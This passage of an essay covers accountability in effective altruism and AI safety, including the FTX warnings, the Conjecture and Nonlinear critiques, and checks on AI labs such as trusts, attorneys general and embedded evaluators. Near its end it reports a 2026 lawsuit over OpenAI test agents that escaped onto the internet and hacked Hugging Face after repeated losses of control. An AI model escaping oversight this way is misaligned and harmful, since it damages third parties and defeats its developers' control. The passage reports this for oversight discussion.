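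Some of TIME's sources said EA leaders treated the dispute as an ordinary start-up quarrel. In an email that TIME saw, a senior member of the movement wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay, was with her during one call to MacAskill and remembers that he "basically threatened" her. MacAskill later said he did not remember threatening anyone. He had since asked the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate her.

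Warning people about Bankman-Fried was risky. Mac Aulay had to leave the United States because her visa depended on her job, and she drew back from the movement. One early employee kept quiet, believing that Bankman-Fried's influence could harm anyone who hoped to work for an EA organisation. But another former employee, who thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, told applicants not to join Alameda and knew of no retaliation. The firm also paid him for shares it had never promised him in writing. Both accounts could be true if Bankman-Fried was generous to people who left quietly but ruthless to those who threatened his control.

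### How the warnings lost their force

TIME sent MacAskill detailed questions, which he declined to answer while an inquiry was under way. He gave his account 13 months later in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). He remembers people describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return for less risk, and expecting Alameda to fail. Instead, Alameda and FTX became very successful, and leading investment firms bought shares in FTX. MacAskill concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. After the collapse, several of the people who had left told him they had thought the same.

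The critics had seen Bankman-Fried mislead people, and they predicted that his firm would fail. When it prospered, many people, including some of the critics, dismissed the evidence of his dishonesty along with the prediction. One former employee wrote in 2023 that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" after FTX succeeded. But dishonest people can run profitable companies, at least for a while, so the profits were very weak evidence that Bankman-Fried had become honest.

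MacAskill also points out that former critics advised FTX's charitable fund in 2022, accepted its grants or traded on the exchange. A commenter called this evidence meaningless, because staying close to FTX gave people access to its money. The objection is fair for the advisers and grant recipients, but weaker for former colleagues who kept much of their own wealth on the exchange, since they stood to lose it if FTX failed. Their behaviour suggests that they thought FTX was solvent, though they could still have distrusted its founder.

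The same objection applies to the leaders who heard the warnings. According to TIME, the fund gave about $33 million in 2022 to organisations connected to MacAskill, so he had an incentive to believe the reassuring explanation. This does not show that he disregarded evidence for money. The fund's other recipients and FTX's professional investors had similar incentives and made the same mistake.

It is unclear exactly what he heard. His list of the complaints is mostly about competence, while TIME's sources stress dishonesty. A commenter asked him to explain the difference but got no answer in the published discussion. Even the people who left Alameda disagree about the cause. One participant, citing a columnist's summary of a book by Michael Lewis, said the dispute was about whether to tell investors that $4 million had gone missing. A former manager then checked the agenda for the meeting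 where the executives offered the buyout and found no such item.

Other warnings did not spread beyond the people who first heard them. In November 2021 a forum member recorded an estimate that FTX had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing customers' money, and lowered it to 5 per cent in March 2022. That month, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of FTX defaulting on customers at 1.3 per cent. The forum member was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud, but had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly to prop up the price of its own tokens. The member told all this to one person, who had forgotten most of it by the time the two next spoke. Others were too busy to talk or afraid to share sensitive information.

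Nobody seems to have been responsible for putting these reports together. In the comments on *Personal reflections on FTX*, one person said they had taken concerns to CEA's community health team and found it short of resources. Another replied that the team dealt with personal conflicts and was never equipped to judge whether a business was well run.

Besides staying silent, MacAskill recommended Bankman-Fried to Musk, who was buying Twitter in 2022. He offered to introduce them, and when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" He could have given a more guarded answer without predicting a fraud, such as that Bankman-Fried was rich and generous but that several former colleagues had called him dishonest.

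### What the inquiries found

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In the month of the collapse, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that people in the movement had had doubts about him.

Effective Ventures, the charity that CEA belonged to, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, says his team reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses. They found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. This finding fits the testimony of three FTX and Alameda executives who pleaded guilty and said that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

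Most people had instead been asking whether EA leaders had handled the earlier warnings sensibly. Effective Ventures did not publish the evidence, saying that publication could expose confidences and waive its legal privileges. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from its board, writes in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that the investigation mainly concerned the charity's own legal exposure. She believes that some leaders ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and then had little interest in reform. The forum post *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* called for a wider inquiry, although its author thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any EA leader had known of the fraud or should have expected it.

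The British charity regulator also examined Effective Ventures. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that the charity kept two trustees with links to FTX out of its decisions about the bankruptcy. But the regulator found a "lack of clarity" about whether the trustees had been acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation at any given time. The charity's British and American arms agreed to pay FTX $26.8 million.

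The Mintz investigation also delayed MacAskill's reply. He had a public statement ready in March 2023, but the investigators reasonably feared it would influence other witnesses, and he recalls them saying that they might resign if he published it. So readers had TIME's allegations for more than a year without his answer, and they never saw the evidence that the investigators had been protecting.

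The affair reduced people's trust in leaders more than their attachment to the movement. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that about half of respondents had new concerns about the leaders of organisations that run the movement. Over 30 per cent had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leadership. Average satisfaction with the community fell by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*. The same summary reports that 47 per cent thought the community had responded well and 21 per cent disagreed.

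A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* found slightly lower trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy. Of the respondents, 46 per cent wanted more change because of FTX, while 26 per cent did not, and 41 per cent thought EA had a leadership vacuum. People who had left in disgust were less likely to answer either survey, so the figures probably understate the loss of trust.

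### Two lessons about character

Bankman-Fried's case changed how people thought about character evidence because he had seemed like someone who didn't need checking. He drove a cheap car and seldom took a day off. MacAskill now warns against a halo effect, in which people assume that someone dedicated to helping others must also be honest.

Many people in the movement concluded that they should pay more attention to reports of bad character. MacAskill draws a different conclusion in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He had heard no misgivings about the three other executives who took part in the fraud, and everyone who described Nishad Singh, one of the three, to him said that Singh seemed kind, thoughtful and honest. MacAskill thinks it would have helped far more to know that FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer. Similarly, a commenter on *Quick Update on Leaving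 the Board of EV* argued that rumour mills are ineffective at detecting fraud.

The two lessons are useful for different decisions. Gossip about Bankman-Fried's honesty could not have revealed that he was taking customers' deposits, and it would have given no reason to suspect Singh. But it was enough to justify small precautions. The forum member who had predicted a 10 per cent risk had also recommended leaving "FTX" out of the charitable fund's name. Leaders could have taken that advice, declined to vouch for Bankman-Fried and asked to see a list of his board members. They would have lost little if he had turned out to be honest.

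### Omega's critique of Conjecture

Seven months after FTX collapsed, two people using the name Omega published a critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. It was the second in a series about AI safety laboratories, after one on Redwood Research. Conjecture had raised about $10 million, some of it from Bankman-Fried, and had at least 22 staff. Omega thought most of Conjecture's research was poor and that it had grown too fast as an organisation.

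They also questioned the "character and trustworthiness" of Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy. They argued that his character mattered more than usual because the company's secrecy policy made him the only person with access to every project. As they understood it, he could also overturn the policy himself. Employees might therefore be unable to tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous.

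Some of their evidence was public. In 2019, as a student, Leahy said he had replicated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. His version was weaker than the smallest model in the GPT-2 series, and he publicly explained his errors. He also changed his mind more than once about releasing language models. Others persuaded him to delay releasing his GPT-2 replica. He later argued for releasing large models through EleutherAI, a research group he helped to found, and then, at Conjecture, adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. These facts are easy to check, but they reveal little about his honesty, because he corrected the student mistake himself and a sincere person could change his mind about releasing models as they became more powerful.

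Omega's most serious charge was that Leahy told people whatever they would find most persuasive. Omega had heard that Conjecture presented itself to investors as a product company and to the safety community as mainly a safety organisation, and that it exaggerated its standing to government officials. They could not give details because their sources had asked for confidentiality. An alignment researcher replied that, as he understood it, Leahy had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The researcher had spoken to current and former staff, but he could not name his sources either.

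Even an exact record of the two pitches might not show whether they were deceptive, because a company that sells products to pay for safety research could truthfully stress products to investors and research to safety donors. The pitches would be deceptive if they left each audience with a false belief about how Conjecture would spend most of its money. A funder could check this by comparing the documents each group received.

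### Conjecture's reply

Omega showed Conjecture a draft and published the company's full response. Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and refused to answer it line by line. They said Omega had hidden the details of private conversations, which made a proper reply impossible, and had treated mistakes Leahy had admitted as signs of low integrity. They agreed that their research output had been weak. They alleged that most of the draft's content came from confidential discussions with people advising FTX's charitable fund. Omega denied this, saying more than 90 per cent came from public information and their own impressions.

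The exchange still improved the critique. Omega made the tone more neutral, stated more clearly that Leahy had admitted his GPT-2 mistake, and removed some figures about hiring plans and a reference to a private conversation. After publication, they added a dated list of further changes.

Readers also improved the post. The alignment researcher objected that advising people not to work at Conjecture required an extremely high standard of evidence. Another participant asked why, when nobody would demand much evidence for a post recommending work there. The researcher then agreed that both kinds of advice should meet the same standard, though he still disliked the wording. Omega then made their advice more precise by naming the kinds of job they thought better and the few people Conjecture might suit.

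Conjecture proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its plans and beliefs. This would have been fairer than singling out one company, and it would have let readers compare the answers. Omega had suggested transferring voting control to an independent board once Conjecture reached a certain value, so that outsiders would have less need to know whether Leahy was trustworthy.

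Oliver Habryka thought the section on character was the most important part of the critique, although he disagreed quite strongly with much of what Omega had written about Conjecture and Redwood. After FTX collapsed, he wanted people to discuss evidence about the character of prominent figures in the field, and he had been considering a post about his own concerns with Conjecture. Another reader welcomed the criticism but felt that the post invaded people's privacy, and doubted that ordinary forum users could judge personal disputes.

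Omega had feared that Conjecture might eventually turn to training ever larger language models. Conjecture has not become one of the companies that train the most capable models, and its leaders have become better known for campaigning against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2024 Leahy and several colleagues published a long argument for stopping the race to build superintelligence, and Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, went on to lead the campaign group ControlAI. This is some evidence against the fear that commercial pressure would overcome the company's concern about safety, but it may only mean that Conjecture never raised enough money to compete. It also does not settle what Leahy told investors.

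### The trouble with anonymity

Another anonymous user soon objected to Omega's method. The objector accepted that anonymity can protect whistleblowers, but argued that people have a right to face their accusers and that readers could not judge Omega's competence or interests. Omega had told readers not to assume the authors had nothing to gain. The objector proposed that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations check anonymous critics' credentials, funding and possible biases.

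A commenter noticed that the objector had apparently created a new account to criticise Omega. The commenter argued that if people were afraid to criticise even an anonymous account under their usual names, Omega had good reason to stay anonymous. The objector denied being inconsistent and offered to go through a checking procedure if somebody set one up.

The panel is a sensible idea because it could tell readers that Omega did not work for a competitor without revealing who they were. In a field this small, however, it would be hard to find panel members with no connection to either side. The panel would also need to speak to Omega's sources, since the critics' credentials do not show whether a secondhand story is true.

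Anonymity did not protect Omega from the strain. One author wrote that the post had taken many weekends, and answering comments several more hours that week. This author took the negative reactions hard because some readers seemed to think the post was meant to deceive people, and suspected that commenters would have been gentler with someone they could identify. The experiments on discouragement measured how suspicion affects the people under scrutiny, but did not measure this strain on critics.

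### The Nonlinear investigation

Nonlinear, which Emerson Spartz and Kat Woods led, funded and incubated AI safety projects. In 2022 two of its employees lived and travelled with the founders. On 7 September 2023 Ben Pace published their accounts, identifying the employees only as Alice and Chloe. They alleged that Nonlinear had paid them very little, blurred the line between work and private life, and intimidated them to stop them from criticising it.

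Pace wrote that he had spent about 320 hours on the investigation over six months. He paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each. Such payments can compensate sources for the risk of speaking, but they also give opponents a reason to doubt what the sources say, especially if the sources expect the money before they finish giving their accounts. Pace disclosed the payments and said that he had looked for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture.

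Pace spoke to the founders at length shortly before publishing. They disputed many of the claims and asked for another week to gather evidence. Pace refused, and Spartz threatened to sue for libel if he didn't wait. Pace and his colleagues worried that a delay would give the founders time to pressure the sources. The threat to sue made that worry more reasonable, though people also threaten to sue when they believe someone is about to publish falsehoods about them.

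Nonlinear published its rebuttal in December 2023, with well over 100 pages of messages and other records. It argued that counting only the employees' cash was misleading because they had also received housing, food and travel. It also disputed a story that Alice had gone hungry while ill abroad because nobody would get her vegan food, and published messages in which Woods offered to help. It included a deliberately one-sided story about Pace to show that this method could make anyone look bad. Nonlinear also attacked the former employees' credibility, which may have made other people more reluctant to report bad treatment.

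Later that month a pseudonymous writer, TracingWoodgrains, argued that Pace had committed a serious wrong by publishing without waiting to see evidence the founders had promised to produce. He compared the investigation unfavourably with professional journalism, where editors would expect a reporter to examine such material first. Pace's defenders answered that he was protecting vulnerable sources, and that organisations under investigation can always ask for more time.

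TracingWoodgrains has the better argument about the extra week. Another seven days would have lengthened a six-month investigation by about 4 per cent, and Pace could have set a final deadline. If he had then found an allegation was wrong, he could have corrected it before thousands of people read it. But the rebuttal did not disprove everything in his post. The two sides agreed that the employees had lived with their employers on a small cash salary, and disagreed mainly about particular incidents and how much pressure the founders had applied. No neutral body has published findings on the two accounts, so readers still have to compare the documents.

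### What better procedures would look like

| | Warnings about Bankman-Fried | Conjecture | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right about his dishonesty, wrong that Alameda would soon fail | Public facts mostly undisputed, private reports unresolved | Some working conditions agreed, several incidents disputed |
| Chance to reply | His managers confronted him directly | The company saw a draft, and Omega printed its reply | A long conversation, but no time to send evidence |
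| Cost to critics | Lost jobs and fear of retaliation | Many weekends and personal strain | About 320 hours and $10,000 |
| Result | Leaders kept working with him | Omega corrected and softened the critique | Two long, conflicting accounts |

The most accurate warnings had the least effect. EA leaders heard them in private conversations, kept no shared record, and faced no public questions when they set them aside. Keeping the warnings private spared Bankman-Fried a public accusation that might have been false, but this was justified only if somebody followed them up. A named person with no stake in his donations could have collected the reports, dated them and asked him for the firm's accounts.

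Omega showed Conjecture a draft before publishing, and this worked well. Omega lost nothing, since the company could not stop publication, and readers got a fairer post. An investigator who fears retaliation can still send the allegations without the sources' names, set a deadline in advance, and leave copies of the evidence with someone else in case of threats. In a very small organisation, leaving out names may not hide the sources, because only two or three people could have witnessed the events. The investigator should then let the sources decide whether to accept the risk.

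Readers also need to know where each claim comes from. They could check Omega's account of the GPT-2 replica themselves, but not what an unnamed funder had heard. Omega marked this difference, which let sceptical readers disregard the unsupported part. Omega could also have asked a trusted outsider to question the unnamed sources and report how many there were, whether they had witnessed the events, and whether they had learned about them independently.

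Critics in all three episodes would have done better to describe conduct before judging the person. A reader can investigate a claim such as "He gave investors figures that his colleagues knew were wrong", and the man's later wealth doesn't affect whether it is true. When the claim is "He is unethical", people may weigh it against his vegan diet and his donations. The Alameda managers' document contained both kinds of statement. Anyone who had kept the specific ones would have known in 2022 which questions to ask about FTX, even though the managers' forecast had failed.

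Corrections take the critic little effort and are valuable to the person criticised, but they reach only some of the readers who saw the original claim. Omega's list of changes helped anyone who returned to the post, but a job applicant who had read only the first version would still have had the harsher advice in mind. Checking a serious allegation before publication is therefore much more valuable than correcting it equally carefully afterwards, and an investigator who has already spent hundreds of hours can usually spare the time.

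## When outside accountability can replace judgements of motive

Many people on both sides of the dispute would welcome checks that protect the public without anyone having to guess what leaders want. A check may improve a leader's thinking, because she knows she will have to explain herself, or it may stop her from acting.

### Having to explain oneself

Psychologists have mostly studied how accountability affects thinking. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that having to justify a judgement makes people more self-critical only under special conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to defend it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. The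 audience should care more about how they reached the judgement than about how it turned out.

If any of these conditions is missing, people can satisfy their audience without thinking harder. They tend to move towards the audience's views when they know them. If they don't know those views, and already expect to be questioned when they first see the evidence, they often engage in what Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism", looking for the objections a critic might raise.

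People who must answer for a decision that has already gone badly tend to look for ways to defend it, and may commit further to a failing plan, according to a summary of this research in Psych Safety's *Accountability*. Fox and Staw found this most among decision-makers with little job security and a sceptical board. A chief executive whose directors already distrust him is in a similar position, so an angry inquiry could make him more committed to his mistake.

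Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

The advice to judge the process more than the result has an exception. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Those who had to answer for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who had to answer for their methods, and the gap grew over time, though the second group was better at sharing knowledge. But forecasters learn within weeks or months whether they were right. The head of an AI company may decide only once whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, so outsiders can't wait for a record of results.

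Accountability can also lead people to please the wrong audience. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to justify themselves sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was less accurate. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses how the details of an accountability system may affect what intelligence analysts say, how they think, or both.

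A forum of AI safety writers is therefore a poor audience for this purpose. Leaders know what most of its members believe, so they can learn to sound worried without thinking any differently. The members also usually comment after a decision has been made. Leaders are more likely to look for their own errors if a reviewer sees the company's plans before training starts and asks questions the company can't predict.

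None of this would improve a leader who is deliberately deceiving people, since he already knows what is wrong with his argument. Restraining him requires someone who can get the facts without his help and act on them.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who hold a special class of shares. The shares let them elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trustees can hold him accountable only through the directors they elect. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees.

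AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed the safety practices of AI companies, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not said how large that majority must be. Amazon and Google might together hold much of it. Even if shareholders never used this power, the threat could keep the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic to publish the full agreement, and said its refusal suggested that the details were embarrassing. That inference is weak, because companies often keep such agreements private, but the request was reasonable.

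An Anthropic employee defended the Trust in a 2025 forum exchange, saying that its shares let it appoint a majority of the board and that changing this without the trustees' approval would be extremely difficult. The company also consulted the trustees about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. The employee had spent about a decade on the boards of non-profits and was frustrated by critics who did not know how such bodies normally work.

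One critic accepted that the Trust had strong legal powers but doubted that it used them. At the time, the board had five members, including both Amodeis, and the critic understood that the Trust had had the power to appoint another director for almost a year but had not done so. He thought the trustees should treat governing Anthropic as their full-time job. The employee answered that it was sensible to take some months to find the right person. The critic thought that what was normal for a board was far too little for a company building technology this dangerous.

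Both may be right, because legal power is only part of what a board needs. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but could not make the dismissal last without the staff's support. The critic therefore suggested some non-legal changes. The Trust could pay a safety researcher, whom Anthropic could not dismiss, to report directly to the trustees. Amodei could tell his staff that if the board tried to remove him, he would not manoeuvre against it and they should not do so on his behalf.

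In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that the Trust did not guarantee the commitments many people expected it to protect. The employee said Anthropic consulted the trustees on this kind of change. They may have agreed that pausing alone was pointless, so the decision does not prove that they were weak.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's structure gives outsiders more to inspect, because the company had to satisfy two state governments before changing it. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the plan if OpenAI met certain conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that fought the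 restructuring, counts 20 concessions.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation also runs a Safety and Security Committee that can demand precautions or stop a release, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains.

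The foundation's directors must meet the attorneys general twice a year, and senior company staff must do so four times a year. OpenAI has to give 21 days' notice before it restricts the foundation's powers. If it breaks the conditions, the states can go to court.

In principle, this is a much stronger check than a promise from Altman. The rule about safety decisions is especially useful because a court could enforce it by asking what the directors discussed. But directors who want to release a profitable product can probably justify it in terms of the mission, such as by citing its benefits to users.

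The overlap between the two boards is a greater weakness. When the restructuring took effect, most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. The Delaware Attorney General required at least two foundation directors, one of them the chair of the safety committee, to be off the company's board within a year, but allowed all the others to stay on both (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). According to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old and new structures, the foundation is also not the only body that can dismiss a company director, so a director who blocks a popular product has to worry about being dismissed by others as well.

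Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company. The old board's attempt to remove Altman is arguably a counterexample, although its failure supports Weissman's broader point.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was more optimistic. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had won concessions ensuring that OpenAI would prioritise safety. On 16 November 2026, he sued both the company and the foundation.

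The lawsuit concerns an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

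OpenAI disputes this account, and no court has yet decided who is right. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had been open about the incident, had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

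Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which comes close to a judgement of motive, but his case doesn't depend on that judgement. Under California's unfair competition law, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, whatever the intent behind them. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and those orders would apply whether or not its chief executive is sincere.

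This kind of check can also be slow. In this case, four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and Musk's suit against OpenAI took about two years to reach a verdict. If the attorney general's allegation about the subpoenas is true, regular meetings did not give state officials the facts they needed when something went wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could work much faster than a court. In September 2026, Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit them, speaking of "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

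On 15 October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can tell the public if it thinks one is unjustified.

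These terms are better than sceptics had reason to expect. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit checking the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish, though Anthropic says it will consider extending the group's rights.

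An evaluator's financial ties to the company it evaluates raise a different problem. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter against giving this role to firms with other significant business at the same company. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms. Readers of its reports can take that into account without accusing any of its staff of dishonesty.

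OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
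- Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside AI models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

The access is narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and that METR will do less extensive work than it had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the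 relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but did not think Altman had kept his word. He noted that the company linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise made in September. He hoped the programme would be a first step.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo negotiated the right to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's freedom to describe its own limits essential. This right is especially useful because readers can treat a refusal like any other evidence, by asking how often a company with nothing to hide would have refused.

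Access does little for evaluators who don't have time to use it. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the company. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A larger team with more time might find things that better access alone would not reveal.

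Under the published terms, an evaluator's main power is to report what it found, and it cannot delay a model's release. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations might achieve little if they had little influence on companies' decisions. The companies also choose their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement. A law can require companies to be audited, as Illinois's audit law is meant to do, but an auditor that a company selects and pays would still have a reason to be lenient.

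### Employees who speak up

Evaluators and officials often need an insider to tell them where to look, and OpenAI once gave insiders a financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

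Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. He could have signed them without reading them closely, as busy executives do, or he could have lied. The terms mattered far more to the people they had silenced than Altman's state of mind did, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise within days, without anyone establishing whether he had lied.

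California has since restricted terms of this kind. A 2025 law, SB 53, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to silence or punish certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the report. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another department may not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, not reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

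This gap may already matter. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

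The public can't tell from these statements whether the dismissals were justified, because a company would call the same conduct a violation whether it was hiding a problem or protecting trade secrets. Whatever the company's motive, if there had been a clear rule about what employees may tell evaluators, staff would have known what was allowed and outsiders could have compared the dismissals with the rule.

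European law goes further in some respects. The EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, protects people who report to public authorities, and those who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. If a whistleblower is mistreated after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The whistleblower therefore doesn't have to prove what a manager was thinking, which is usually the hardest part of such a case. The directive may give an employee in San Francisco little practical help, though.

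### Judging a plan by the power it creates

These checks deal with leaders who already have power, but Richard Ngo has proposed a way to judge plans for acquiring it. In 2024 he described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to choose strategies that increase its own power, whatever its members intend. Examples include raising large sums of money, placing people in government and gaining influence within AI companies. Ngo thinks such strategies have costs that their supporters may overlook, because outsiders can't easily distinguish people who want power in order to do good from people who just want power, and tend to resist both. He does not claim that the strategies are selfish, or even wrong.

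Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's terms in 2017 on similar grounds. Anyone can apply the test to a published plan by asking who would gain power, over whom, and who could take it back.

Oliver Habryka objected to how Ngo applied the idea, because he did not think Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, or MIRI belonged in the same group as Open Philanthropy and the organisations around it. Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone, and Habryka said he had tried to reduce EA's influence. He had spent most of his career trying to build neutral institutions that help other people make better decisions, because he expected plans that depended on his friends becoming powerful to end in conflict with others who wanted power.

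Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian insisting he has nothing to do with the Baptists. The differences matter to the people involved, but an outsider sees groups that share many aims and often support the same policies. He also argued that many proposals to regulate AI would let people from the safety community decide which models companies may build. He readily agreed that Lightcone sought power less than most. Habryka accepted that the question was one of degree, but thought Ngo underestimated how hostile the factions had become.

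Both descriptions can be useful. Someone who wants to know whether Lightcone would cover up for Open Philanthropy should pay attention to their quarrel. A politician deciding whom to put in charge of testing AI models should notice how many candidates share friends, former employers and beliefs about the danger from AI.

The same concern applies to the evaluators. METR grew out of an organisation that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and its staff come from the same small field as the safety researchers they assess. They know enough to ask good questions, but may be somewhat reluctant to embarrass people they know. If governments required every AI company to admit evaluators from this community, that community would gain a great deal of power. This might well be worthwhile, but it would be safer if several organisations with different backgrounds did the evaluations and could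 contradict one another.

### Where character still matters

The leaders whom these checks are supposed to bind helped to design most of them, and can often weaken them.

| Check | What it can do | How it could lose its force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Appoint and remove directors | A large majority of shareholders changes it, or trustees avoid conflict |
| OpenAI's foundation | Appoint and remove directors, stop a release | Its directors also run the company |
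| State attorneys general | Demand documents, go to court | The company delays, or a settlement asks for little |
| Embedded evaluators | Inspect systems, publish findings | The company narrows their access or replaces them |
| Protected employees | Report dangers to officials | The company dismisses them for another stated reason |

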